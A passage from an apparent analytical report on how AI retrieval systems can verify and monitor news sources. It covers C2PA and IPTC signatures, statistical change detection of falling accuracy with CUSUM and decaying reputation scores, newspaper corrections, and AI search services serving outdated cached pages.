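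The camera had signed a picture it had not taken, so Horshack didn't need to break the signature or steal the key. The hash matched the picture and the certificate was genuine. A similar failure occurs when a newspaper's server automatically signs an article that a hacker has entered.

Nikon's remedy also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Anyone with the camera might have used the flaw, and revoking a certificate does not separate honest pictures from forgeries, so Nikon had to revoke all the certificates.

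### The list of verified news publishers

Since version 2.0 of its standard, from January 2024, C2PA has intended its own trust list to cover certificates for hardware and software. A check against that list can confirm that an approved camera or editing program signed a picture, but it does not necessarily show whether a news organization such as the BBC published it, which an AI system may need to know.

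The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a separate list of publishers. It launched the list with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR (IPTC, 2024), and has since added Deutsche Welle, AFP, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. These organisations can sign their output as themselves, but the list does not show how much of it they sign.

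Under the policy that IPTC updated on 2 November 2026, a publisher needs two approvals, in either order. IPTC verifies the publisher's identity, and a certificate authority confirms that the organisation is registered and that the applicant is acting for it. Each certificate may serve only one organisation, so a supplier that signs for several publishers can't put its shared certificate on IPTC's list of verified publishers. If it could, all its customers would appear to be verified. This rule would prevent a company that fills part of a newspaper's website with press releases from using a shared certificate to sign as a verified publisher.

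IPTC keeps expired certificates on the list so that validators can still check old content, and it normally leaves revoked ones there too. A developer who imports the list without checking for revoked certificates could therefore accept a signature from a stolen key long after the publisher had reported the theft.

According to IPTC's *Media Provenance*, IPTC vouches only for the publisher's identity and makes no claims about the truth of the content. Someone who bought the whole company would own the organisation that the certificate names. Publishers must report certain changes to their details, but a sale alone does not make the next article fail the check.

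Signature checks can expose someone who buys only a lapsed domain. The people who revived the Ashland Daily Tidings had its web address, but they would not have had a private key belonging to the old company. If the Tidings had signed its journalism and AI systems had required those signatures, the new articles would have failed the check. This is an advantage over TLS, which identifies the domain regardless of who holds it.

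C2PA also tests the products that create and check credentials. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Kaptur (2026) reports that only approved hardware and software can now produce signatures that validate as trusted. A validator has to load IPTC's separate publisher list to recognise the publishers on it.

### Few news images have credentials

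Signed news images are still rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* describes a survey that collected images from news websites in several countries. By July 2026, it had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen of these images passed validation, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes typically happen when a content delivery network re-encodes a picture to make it load faster.

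OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva, a design company, two. No news publisher had signed any of them. The survey doesn't show how often the BBC or AFP signs its images, since it may have included few or none of them. But a system that accepted only signed pictures would have rejected almost all of this sample.

The survey also can't show how many of the other images once had credentials. C2PA warns users that taking a screenshot, or exporting a picture through a program that removes metadata, can strip the credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, acknowledges in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* that the metadata is "easily stripped". It proposes adding an invisible watermark and a *fingerprint*, a number computed from the picture's visible content. Either can help a validator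 find the original manifest in a database. Watermarks can fail too, and fingerprints give only a probable match.

There is no good estimate of how often news images lose their credentials, but evidence from social media shows that uneven support is a problem. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the standard, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that "display on platforms is inconsistent". A platform may read the data without showing it, so a missing label does not prove that the platform removed the credential.

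The rarity of signatures limits what a system can infer when one is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher signs 99% of its pictures and that 30% of the signed ones lose their credentials as they spread. About 31% of genuine copies would then have no signature. If forgeries never have one, a missing signature would roughly triple the odds that a picture is forged. If the system got its pictures directly from the publisher and no credentials were lost on the way, a missing signature would multiply those odds by 100. If the publisher signed only 0.22% of its pictures, a missing signature would hardly change the odds.

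### Signed text and AI retrieval

AI systems mostly retrieve text from news sites, and the standard has only recently begun to support text properly. Version 2.3, dated January 2026, added a way to embed credentials in plain text. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes a software library that supports the three methods in version 2.4. One method encodes the manifest in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Another places it in a marked block in structured text, and the third places it in the code of a web page.

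A retrieval system could easily lose these credentials. These systems often strip a page's code, remove unusual characters and cut the article into short passages before storing it. Even an exact passage would not match a hash of the whole article. A developer would therefore need to check the signature when the article arrives and save the result with every passage.

There is little public evidence that any AI search or retrieval system uses Content Credentials to choose sources. The credentials may also be lost before a system can check them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reported uploading an OpenAI-generated image to ChatGPT and finding that the copy available in the chat had no credentials, though OpenAI's verification page still detected them in the original file. This is a single report about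 an uploaded image, so it does not show how ChatGPT handles images from the web. It is still a reason to test the whole process and not only the validator.

### What the checks are worth

Provenance checks can pass even when a trusted source is compromised, because a hacker with a stolen login gets genuine signatures. Labeling a false article "verified" may also make a model more likely to treat it as true. Developers can reduce this second risk by recording exactly what the check established, such as "signed by this publisher at this time", instead of using a general label of reliability.

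The objection is weaker as an argument against checking signatures at all, because many false items come from people with no access to the publisher. Suppose the newspaper that reports a bank's collapse also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance on any given night that an impostor gets an item accepted under its name. If the impostor chooses to report the collapse half the time, the reader's confidence in the report falls to about 14%. A signature check that stopped every impostor would restore it to the 64% of the earlier example. The check could not raise confidence further, because most of the remaining risk comes from the intruder, whose reports would pass.

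An authentication pass also helps locate the problem. The headers of the first false Kyiv Independent email showed that the hackers had access to the paper's real mailing system. Gândul described the sender's address as similar to the paper's, which might have suggested an impostor. The headers did not identify the hackers, but they showed that the paper and its mailing service had to make the repair. The hackers had also reached a database of readers' email addresses. If they later sent fake newsletters to those addresses from their own server, authentication should expose the fakes.

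Signatures can also make a recall much easier. If a system stores each article's signature, publisher and time, the publisher can send a signed list of the false articles after an attack, and the system can find and delete those exact items. If the publisher can't identify them all, the system can set aside everything the publisher signed during the intrusion. This is less precise because it can remove genuine items too. At the Kyiv Independent, it would have removed Rudenko's apology along with the false emails. The system also has to record which articles it used for each answer, because its summaries do not carry the original signatures.

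Publishers can make a stolen login less useful by keeping the signing key outside the content management system. If a second editor has to approve each signature on a separate device, an intruder with one password can publish an article but can't sign it. This would also obstruct a dishonest employee acting alone. However, it would delay breaking news and achieve little if the second editor approved everything without reading it.

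The table applies when the publisher signs automatically, without a second editor, and the system compares the signer's name with the expected publisher. "Caught" means the content fails the check, and "missed" means it passes despite the problem.

| Route | TLS | DKIM | Signed feed | Content Credentials with a publisher list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor site | Caught if the system knows the real domain | Caught if the system knows the real domain | Caught | Caught if the system requires the publisher's signature |
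| Altered copy | Caught in transit, missed if someone reposts it elsewhere | Caught if the change affects a signed part | Caught if the change came after signing | Caught, unless someone strips the credential and the system accepts unsigned copies |
| Stolen login | Missed | Missed, as at the Kyiv Independent | Missed | Missed |
| Insider | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| New owner of the company | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the certificate is revoked |
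| New holder of a lapsed domain | Missed | Missed | Caught if the old company kept its key | Caught if the system requires the old company's signature |
| Honest error | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

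## Detecting a fall in accuracy

An intruder with a stolen login, a dishonest employee and a new owner can all publish false statements that pass every signature check. An operator can still catch some of these statements by comparing what a source publishes with what turns out to be true. If the source starts making more mistakes than it used to, the operator's software can raise a *quality-degradation alert*, a warning that measurements of the source's output have departed from its past record. This method can detect a source that has become generally unreliable, but it is slow and usually misses a single false story.

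### From articles to right and wrong claims

The unit of measurement is the claim, a single statement that someone could find to be right or wrong. The false PAP dispatch contained at least two, one about a mobilisation in Poland and one about sending citizens to Ukraine. A person or a language model lists the claims in each article. Software makes this step easy, but it can lose the context. "The minister said that unemployment had fallen" is accurate if the minister said it, even if unemployment rose. In that case, a program that shortens the sentence to "unemployment fell" will count a correct report as an error.

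Checking every claim is impractical, so the operator checks a sample, say 5%. The sample is random because checkers who chose suspicious-looking claims would overestimate the source's error rate, and a source's owner who knew which claims they would choose could keep those accurate.

An operator may want to check important claims more often than routine ones, as long as they adjust the estimated error rate for the difference. Suppose a source makes 100 important claims, of which 6% are wrong, and 900 routine ones, of which 1% are wrong. The true error rate is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. If the operator checks half of the important claims and 2% of the routine ones, about 4.7% of the checked claims will be wrong. To estimate the true rate, the operator counts each important error as 2 and each routine error as 50, because they checked only one in 2 important claims and one in 50 routine ones.

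Checking stories takes the most work. Stray, a writer on journalism, proposed that newsrooms continuously check a random sample of their own stories, and thought one person could check a couple a day. He estimated that checking 60 of 1,000 stories a month would be enough to estimate the share with errors to within about 10 percentage points. The standard formula for the margin of error gives about 12 points if half the stories contain an error.

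The checkers can wait for the outcome, as with a report that a bridge will open in June, or compare the claim with reference data such as court records and share prices. Reference data can mislead too. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 55 websites that publish stock-market data, using a vote among five popular financial sites as the answer key. Bloomberg, one of the five, agreed with the key only 83% of the time, possibly because it defines some figures differently. When the researchers examined 25 stock figures by hand, they attributed 46% of the inconsistencies to ambiguous definitions, 34% to out-of-date data and only 11% to what seemed to be plain errors.

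Finally, the operator records each claim as right, wrong or unresolved. Unresolved claims should stay on the record because a source whose claims are becoming harder to confirm may deserve attention, even if nobody has proved any of them false.

### How often newspapers make mistakes

An alert needs a normal error rate for comparison, and the published rates for newspapers are high. Since 1936, researchers have mailed articles to the people named in them, asking those people to point out mistakes. Stray lists eight such surveys of American newspapers up to 2005, in which between 41% and 61% of stories had at least one error.

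Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated this survey of news sources with 1,000 articles from each country. Sources who replied found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones, compared with 48% in an earlier American survey. Only 15% of the Italians replied, so the researchers treated that result as exploratory. The most common complaints in Switzerland were inaccurate headlines and misquotations. Earlier studies had found that reporters often disputed what their sources called errors. Comparing stories with official records, the other established method, avoids these disputes but leaves most of a story's content unchecked.

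These figures are compatible with a low error rate per claim. If a story contains 30 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 45% of stories will contain at least one error. An operator therefore has to use the same measure over time, because a source's accuracy would appear to fall suddenly if its record switched from counting wrong claims to counting stories with any error.

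Errors also tend to cluster within articles. Slate reported on a survey in which about 69% of 3,600 people replied and found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about 49% of those reviewed. The errors averaged slightly more than one per story reviewed, and if they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 65% of the stories. Several claims from one article are therefore weaker evidence about the source than the same number from different articles, so it is safer to check one claim per article.

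### Mistakes by the checker

A language model can check claims far more cheaply than a person, but even a fairly good automated checker can distort the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. For a source with a true error rate of 2%, it will report

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%$$

and nearly three quarters of the errors it reports will be its own. If the source's true error rate rises to 10%, the reported rate rises to 13.5%. A fivefold increase now looks like a doubling, which is harder to detect. A person can recheck every claim the software rejects, which removes the false accusations but not the errors it missed.

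Missed errors make a bad source look better than it is. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of used phones whose public score counts every honest disclosure of a defect but only those lies that somebody detects. Under their updating rule, a seller who lies about 20% of the faulty phones, and whom buyers catch a quarter of the time, would settle at a score of

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.25} \approx 94\%$$

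although the true honesty rate is 80%. In a news record the effect is slightly larger, because a checker who misses a false claim usually marks it as correct. The same figures would then give 95%.

An automated checker that searches the web may also find the source's own article, or copies of it on other sites, and count these as confirmation. The operator should exclude the source and copies of its articles from the search. Hiding the source's name from the checking model also makes sense, because Kumar and Chopra found that most models they tested accepted a wrong answer when it was credited to a "verified source".

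### Why a lifetime average reacts too slowly

The obvious way to summarize a record of right and wrong claims is the share that were right. Nakov (2020), in *Can We Spot the "Fake News" Before It Was Even Written?*, argues for rating outlets in advance, because nobody can check every article in time. A system can then use the rating as a *reliability prior*, the weight it gives a source before it examines a particular item. This is sensible as long as the outlet remains as reliable as it was when rated.

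Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a widely used formula for such a score. With $r$ right claims and $s$ wrong ones, the expected accuracy of the next claim is

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 come from a *uniform prior*, the assumption that before any evidence every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A new source therefore starts at 50%. A source with seven right claims and one wrong claim scores 8/10, or 80%.

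A source with 980 checked claims right and 20 wrong has a score of 981/1,002, or about 98%. If an attacker then takes over and the next 50 checked claims are all false, the score falls only to 981/1,052, or about 93%. A system that accepts any source above 90% would still accept this one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result doesn't measure the source's current accuracy. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the model behind the formula assumes a fixed probability of good behaviour. The 980 right claims are excellent evidence of the source's accuracy under its previous management, but little evidence of its accuracy under the attacker. Online marketplaces have the same problem. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (2014) notes that sellers can cheat when their scores add up or average all past feedback, because old feedback counts for so much.

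### Forgetting old evidence

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a *forgetting factor*, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of old evidence each time new evidence arrives:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + (1 \text{ if right}), \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + (1 \text{ if wrong})$$

With $\lambda = 0.98$, the weight of all earlier evidence falls by 2% with each new claim, so the total weight levels off at $1/0.02 = 50$. For a source with a steady 2% error rate, $r$ is about 49 and $s$ about 1, which gives a score of 50/52, or 96%. After 50 false claims in a row, $r$ falls to about 17.8, $s$ rises to about 32.2, and the score drops to 36%.

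That result assumes the operator has discounted evidence from the beginning. If the operator keeps an ordinary tally of 980 and 20 and introduces the 2% discount only when the attack begins, the old tally still outweighs the new evidence and the score falls only to about 90%.

| Method | Before the attack | After 10 false claims | After 50 false claims | After 50 more, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
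| Lifetime tally | 97.9% | 96.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| 2% discount from the beginning | 96.2% | 78.9% | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| 2% discount added when the attack begins | 97.9% | 96.8% | 89.9% | 91.4% |

Forgetting makes the score noisier. For an honest source with a 2% error rate, chance alone typically moves the discounted average by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for an average over 1,000 claims. Three honest errors in a row would lower the score from 96% to 91%. Such a source makes three or more errors in 50 claims, not necessarily in a row, about 8% of the time.

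Discounting old claims also throws away useful history. A newspaper with 50,000 correct claims ends up with the same score as a website with a few hundred. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends keeping a separate measure of uncertainty, $u = 2/(r+s+2)$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Without discounting, $u$ would be 0.2% after 1,000 claims, but with a 2% discount it never falls below about 4%. An operator can avoid the loss by storing the whole record and calculating both a long-term and a recent score from it.

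A score that gives less weight to older behaviour discounts bad behaviour as well as good. As the table shows, 50 correct claims would bring the attacked source back to 76%, and another 50 to about 90%. An attacker could easily copy that many accurate stories from other newspapers. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which concerns networks of physical devices, uses two forgetting factors and applies the smaller one to good behaviour, so that good behaviour loses weight faster than bad. This slows the recovery of an attacker's score, but also that of an honest newspaper that has regained control of its website.

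### The cumulative-sum test

A score estimates a source's accuracy, but the operator also needs a rule for deciding when that accuracy has changed. *Change detection* is the branch of statistics for deciding when a sequence of observations starts to follow a different pattern. E. S. Page published its best-known method, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, in 1954. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, the aim is to detect a real change quickly while keeping false alarms rare.

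The operator begins by choosing two error rates, for example 2% for the source's normal behaviour and 10% for a source that has gone bad. Each checked claim is then evidence for one or the other. An error is five times as likely at the higher rate, and a correct claim is slightly less likely. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their logarithms add, so the test uses the logarithm of each ratio:

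$$\text{error: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} = +1.61, \qquad \text{correct claim: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} = -0.085$$

After each check, the software adds the appropriate number $x_t$ to a running score $S$, which it never allows to fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

It raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a threshold, here 4.

The floor at zero keeps a compromised source's earlier accuracy, however long it lasted, from hiding its new errors. Without the floor, the source with 980 right and 20 wrong claims would have a score of about −51. Even if its error rate then rose to 10%, the score would take about 600 checks to climb back to zero.

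At an error rate of 10%, the average change per check is

$$0.10 \times 1.61 - 0.90 \times 0.085 \approx 0.084$$

so the score needs roughly $4/0.084 \approx 48$ checked claims to reach the threshold. If the operator checks 5% of what the source publishes, that is about 950 published claims, of which about 95 are false. The exact average is slightly lower, at about 43 checks, because the floor keeps the score from sinking while it waits for the first error. Checking 20% of the output instead of 5% would cut the delay to about 240 published claims but cost four times as much.

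If every claim a source makes is false, the alarm goes off after three checks, since three errors add up to 4.83. With a 5% sample, the source would publish about 60 claims on average before the third check.

While the error rate stays at 2%, the score loses about 0.05 per check on average and spends most of its time near zero. Occasionally, several honest errors come close together and set off a false alarm. Statisticians call the average wait before a false alarm the *average run length to false alarm*, a measure that *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) uses alongside the worst-case delay. With these settings, the wait is about 1,750 checked claims, or 35,000 published ones. False alarms are therefore rare for one source, but not for an operator monitoring hundreds of sources. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer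 and detection slower.

### Small and gradual changes

With these settings, the score tends to rise only if the error rate exceeds about 5%. If an attacker falsifies 2% of a source's claims and the source makes honest errors in another 2%, the total of 4% stays below that level, and the attack might go unnoticed for a very long time. The decline of the newspaper in the earlier example, whose serious errors rose from 1% to 4% over three years, might also go unnoticed.

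The operator can run a second test for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. Each error adds only 0.69, because an error is twice as likely at the higher rate. With the same threshold, detection takes about 500 checked claims, or 10,000 published ones. This delay may be acceptable for a newspaper in slow decline, but it would be much too long for a hijacked one.

The operator's estimate of the normal error rate also has to be right. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) simulated the case in which the operator doesn't know this rate, using 20,000 random sequences for each setting. With the wrong normal rate, CUSUM took an average of 13 observations to detect the largest change in one group of simulations and 487 to detect the smallest. A source with a short record is therefore hard to monitor. So is one that an attacker already controlled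 when the operator began measuring, because the operator would treat the attacker's error rate as normal.

Some sources offer too little to check. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, tested CUSUM on ratings that Bitcoin traders gave one another, after adding simulated attackers to the real data. CUSUM had an AUC (the chance that a method ranks a random attacker below a random honest trader) of 0.749, compared with 0.704 for a simple moving average. But the median trader had only two ratings. Butt calculated that with two ratings, no detector that looked at each trader separately could score above 0.451 against a strategic attacker, on a scale where 1 means finding every attacker and accusing nobody else. A village newspaper that makes a few checkable claims a week has the same problem, although an operator can choose to check all of them,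 whereas Butt was limited to the ratings that traders had left.

### When the truth arrives late

The calculations so far assume that the checker immediately knows whether a claim is true. In practice, it may take an evening to confirm that a company has gone bankrupt and a year to find out whether a ministry planned to close ten hospitals.

Suppose a source makes 100 checkable claims a day, the operator checks five of them, and each check takes 30 days to resolve. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the 48 checks cover about ten days of output, but the last result arrives about 40 days after the change. By then the source has published about 4,000 claims, 400 of them false.

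Hospitals that monitor patients' results have studied this delay. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version of CUSUM that counts a patient as a failure if something bad happens within a fixed number of days, so it can't record a success until that time has passed. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) applied such a test to surgical implants with a one-year period and found that it lagged about a year behind methods that used each failure as it occurred.

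A news operator could likewise record an error as soon as it comes to light, but this creates a new bias that always makes the latest week look worse than it was. A government may deny a false story within minutes, while true stories from the same day may take weeks to confirm. A fair comparison uses records of the same age, for example by comparing errors found within two days of publication this week with those found within two days of publication in earlier weeks.

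Some true statements also become false later. A newspaper may correctly report that the economy grew by 0.3%, and the statistics office may revise the figure to 0.1% three months afterwards. The checker should use the figure that was official on the day of publication. Otherwise, the newspaper's error rate will depend on how often statisticians revise their work.

However the operator handles these delays, an accuracy record is a poor way to stop a false story while it is spreading. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which some very viral claims received more than half of their shares within ten minutes.

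### Wars and other changes of subject

A source's error rate can rise because the news has become harder to report accurately. In a war, officials lie, reporters can't reach the scene, and casualty figures change by the hour, so honest newspapers make more mistakes. If a good newspaper's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the running score will drift upwards and eventually set off the alarm. The alarm will have correctly detected a fall in accuracy, but nobody has compromised the newspaper.

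Hospitals adjust for a similar difference, since a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them. The software package's version of the test allows a separate expected failure probability $p_i$ for each patient. A news operator can likewise set a separate expected error rate for each topic. If 6% of claims about a war are normally wrong, and the operator wants to detect a fivefold increase to 30%, an error still adds 1.61 to the score, but a correct claim now subtracts $\ln(0.94/0.70) \approx 0.29$ instead of 0.085. The score of an honest war reporter then stays near zero. In a new war, the only evidence for the expected rate may be the error rates of other newspapers.

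Keeping a separate score for each topic also helps against an attacker who targets only one. Suppose a source normally has a 2% error rate on every topic, and 10% of its claims concern the war. An attacker raises the error rate on the war to 20% and leaves the other topics unchanged. The overall error rate rises only to 3.8%, which is below the 5% at which the combined score tends to rise. A separate score for the war would reach the threshold after about 16 checked war claims, or about 160 checks across all topics.

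Scoring each subject separately leaves less evidence for each score. If a source covers ten subjects equally and its error rate rises to 10% on all of them, each subject's score receives a tenth of the checks, so a given score takes ten times as long to reach the threshold as an overall score would. An operator can keep both kinds of score, although each additional test adds false alarms.

### Evidence from real sources

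Few studies have measured the accuracy of the same sources repeatedly. Li and colleagues did so for a month in 2011 with 55 stock-market sites, and for another month with 38 sites that publish flight times. Accuracy averaged 86% for the stock sites and 80% for the flight sites. In both groups, about 60% of the sites had a standard deviation of less than 5 percentage points over the month. Four stock sites and one flight site varied by more than 10 points, and the least steady varied by 33. A fixed normal error rate would be reasonable for most of these sites but misleading for a few.

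One of the sites, StockSmart, had effectively been abandoned. It stayed online but stopped refreshing its data after 1 June 2011, and in July only 6% of its figures were correct. No attacker was involved, but an accuracy check with the settings above would probably have raised the alarm after three or four checks. The same settings would also have flagged most of the other sites, because an average error rate of 14% is far above the 2% set as normal in the test.

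Most research on changes of ownership hasn't measured accuracy. *A Dynamic Embedding Model of the Media Landscape* (2019) found that after Sinclair Broadcast Group bought local television stations in the United States in 2017, they began to cover more of the same events as its other stations. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) examined 39 changes of newspaper ownership and found no evidence that the papers' political slant moved towards that of the new owner's other papers. These results are compatible, since an owner can change which events an outlet covers without changing its slant, but neither shows whether the outlets made more mistakes.

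No published study appears to have tested CUSUM, or any similar method, on the accuracy of real news outlets before and after a known compromise. The delays calculated here therefore follow from the assumptions and have not been confirmed for an actual newspaper. Surveys of newspaper errors can't fill this gap, because most measured each paper only once.

### The single planted lie

The test almost always fails against an attacker who needs only one false story. With a 5% sample, the story has a 95% chance of going unchecked. If it is checked, it adds 1.61 to the running score, well below the threshold of 4, and 19 correct claims bring the score back to zero. The lie would set off the alarm only if honest errors had already raised the score to about 2.4. Lowering the threshold to 1.6 would catch the lie if it were checked, but every honest mistake found would also set off the alarm. For a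 good source, that means a false alarm about every 50 checks.

Giving older claims less weight doesn't help either, since one false claim lowers the discounted score only from 96% to 94%. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recommends comparing short-term and long-term behaviour to catch people who build a reputation and then exploit it. This can work if the exploitation lasts long enough to affect the short-term figure.

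Fraudsters have long built up good reputations in order to exploit them. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but the ratings had not revealed the fraud. Someone who hacks a newspaper doesn't have to build a reputation first, because its journalists have already earned one through honest reporting.

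In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller whose reputation score adjusts slowly gains nothing by alternating between building up a reputation and exploiting it, compared with keeping it at one well-chosen level. The model assumes that the seller cares about average sales over a long period and that every sale is worth the same. In simulations with seasonal demand, however, alternating did help. An attacker who wants to influence an election or a share price is closer to the seasonal case, because one lie on the right day may be worth more than many lies on other days.

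In the formula for the collapsed bank, an accuracy record mainly helps to estimate $e$, the chance of an honest mistake, and is much less useful for estimating $c$, the chance of compromise. Even 1,000 checked claims with no errors would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 0.3%, which is 30 times the 1 in 10,000 risk of compromise in that example. The attacker also chooses when to strike, so a year without an attack is weak evidence that there won't be one tomorrow.

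The operator therefore has to check every startling claim before the system repeats it, whatever the source's score. This need not take much work. If one claim in 1,000 is startling enough to need checking, a source that makes 100 claims a day would require about three checks a month.

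## Corrections, retractions and outside ratings

Checking a sample of a source's claims takes a lot of work, and other people may already have done some of it. Newspapers publish corrections, and rating companies employ journalists to grade news sites. The operator of an AI system can collect both kinds of evidence with little effort. But a hijacked site may publish no corrections, and its rating may date from before the hijacking.

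### Why the correction rate can improve as a source gets worse

A source's *correction rate* is the share of its items that it later corrects. It depends on the share of items that contain an error ($e$), the share of those errors that the source notices ($d$), and the share of noticed errors that it admits ($a$):

$$\text{correction rate} = e \times d \times a$$

Suppose an honest outlet makes an error in 2% of its items, notices half of these errors and corrects every one it notices. Its correction rate is $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1\%$. Then a new owner takes over, the error rate rises to 20%, and the outlet stops correcting anything, so its correction rate falls to 0%. Errors are now ten times as common, but anyone who treats corrections as a sign of bad work would conclude that the outlet had improved.

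The correction rate can also rise when an outlet improves. If the honest outlet hires an editor to handle complaints and notices 80% of its errors, its correction rate rises to 1.6%, although it makes no more mistakes than before. Ranking newspapers by how few corrections they publish would penalise the ones that look hardest for errors.

A sudden stop in corrections is more useful evidence. An outlet that publishes 600 items a month and corrects 1% of them would average six corrections a month. If corrections are independent, the chance of a month with none is about 1 in 400. At the same rate, an outlet that publishes 50 items a month would have no corrections in about 61% of months, so the operator would need to see a year without corrections for equally strong evidence. An attacker who knows about this test can pass it by correcting a few misspelt names every month.

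### Errors that outsiders find

A better measure is the number of errors that outsiders find and the source leaves uncorrected. Suppose outsiders find 30% of the errors in the example. In 1,000 items, the honest outlet makes 20 errors and outsiders find 6. The outlet notices and corrects 10 errors, including those 6, so the measure is 0. After the takeover, the outlet makes 200 errors, outsiders find 60, and the outlet corrects none of those, so the measure is 60.

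This count depends on how closely outsiders look. If most of them lost interest after the takeover and found only 3% of the errors, they would again find 6. The operator should therefore also record the share left uncorrected, which would rise from 0% to 100% in either case.

The measure needs a dated list of errors with the evidence for each. Entries can come from fact-checkers, rival newspapers, official records and people named in the stories. The operator also needs a copy of each article as first published, another from the end of a fixed period such as 14 days, and any correction notices. The list should record when somebody told the source about each error, because a source can't correct an error it doesn't know about.

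Someone has to check the complaints, since a hostile group could submit false ones. Few outsiders check a village newspaper, so its list of complaints may be almost empty. Like an accuracy record, this measure is too slow to stop a single false story.

### How corrections reach machines

News agencies have the most direct method of retracting a story. When an agency finds a serious error, it can send its clients a *kill notice*, an instruction to remove the story and not use it. NewsML-G2, a format that agencies use to exchange news, gives each item an identifier, a version number and a status such as "usable", "withheld" or "canceled". A client's software can use the identifier to find the bad story. If the software saved the text without the identifier, it may be unable to match the notice to its copy.

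Newspapers usually add a note to the corrected article, and some also list corrections on a separate page. A retrieval system may find the article without finding that page. If the system cuts articles into short passages, it may also separate the false sentence from the note at the bottom. An update stamp such as "Updated 14:05" gives the time of a change but not its content, and editors use the same stamp whether they corrected a death toll or added a photograph.

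Publishers can also put the date of the last change in JSON-LD, a block of structured data in the page's code that readers don't see. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether AI search services read such blocks. They put unguessable codes in different parts of their own web pages and asked services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to repeat them. All three returned the codes in the ordinary text, but none returned those in JSON-LD or any that appeared only after the browser ran a script. A correction notice should therefore be in the visible text of the article.

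Many changes come with no notice. An editor who removes a false sentence without telling readers makes a *silent edit*, as did the hackers who rewrote the old Detektor Media story. Comparing archived copies can reveal both kinds of change, but an archive can miss one that is reversed before the next copy. An operator could skip most harmless updates by looking only for changed names, figures and quotations in articles more than a week old.

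Scientific journals have a more orderly system. A journal that withdraws a paper publishes a retraction notice and often adds "RETRACTED:" to the title. The Retraction Watch database lists these papers, and Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, distributes the list in a format software can read.

### Answers from outdated copies

Even a clear correction on the right page may take a day or more to reach a chatbot's answer. Chen and colleagues had AI services read a page, changed it, and asked about it again after various delays. The services had kept copies of the page, and while OpenAI's began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's software had fetched the new version, its answers were still outdated about 60% of the time, so a publisher can't tell from its server records whether a correction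 has reached users.

These services also reused a copy fetched for one customer to answer another's question. The false PAP dispatch was online for only eight minutes the first time, but a single question during that time could have led a service to store it. If services treat a deleted page like a changed one, other users might have received the false story long after the agency withdrew it.

On 90 real homepages that change often, 65% of the Anthropic service's answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. Google's service almost always gave current values in a related test of constantly rising numbers, such as the count of blocks in a blockchain. Companies can change these practices quickly. The researchers' own pages carried a "no-store" instruction, meaning that software should not keep a copy. Anthropic's service began to obey it in mid-October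 2026, during the study, while OpenAI's and xAI's services ignored it throughout.

Taking a site offline during an attack may cause a further delay. Chen and colleagues made pages return an error, repaired them and asked Anthropic's service about them again. The service did not reload the pages during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept answering that they were broken. A newspaper's explanation of an attack could be unavailable to the service for just as long.

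The age of the copy matters because chatbots are good at repeating what they retrieve. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports. Chatbots that retrieved a correct source almost always answered correctly. They would probably repeat an outdated version just as faithfully, including errors the publisher has since corrected.

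### Whether AI systems notice retractions

No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots notice newspaper corrections. The closest evidence is on retracted research papers, which should be easier to notice because a public database lists them.

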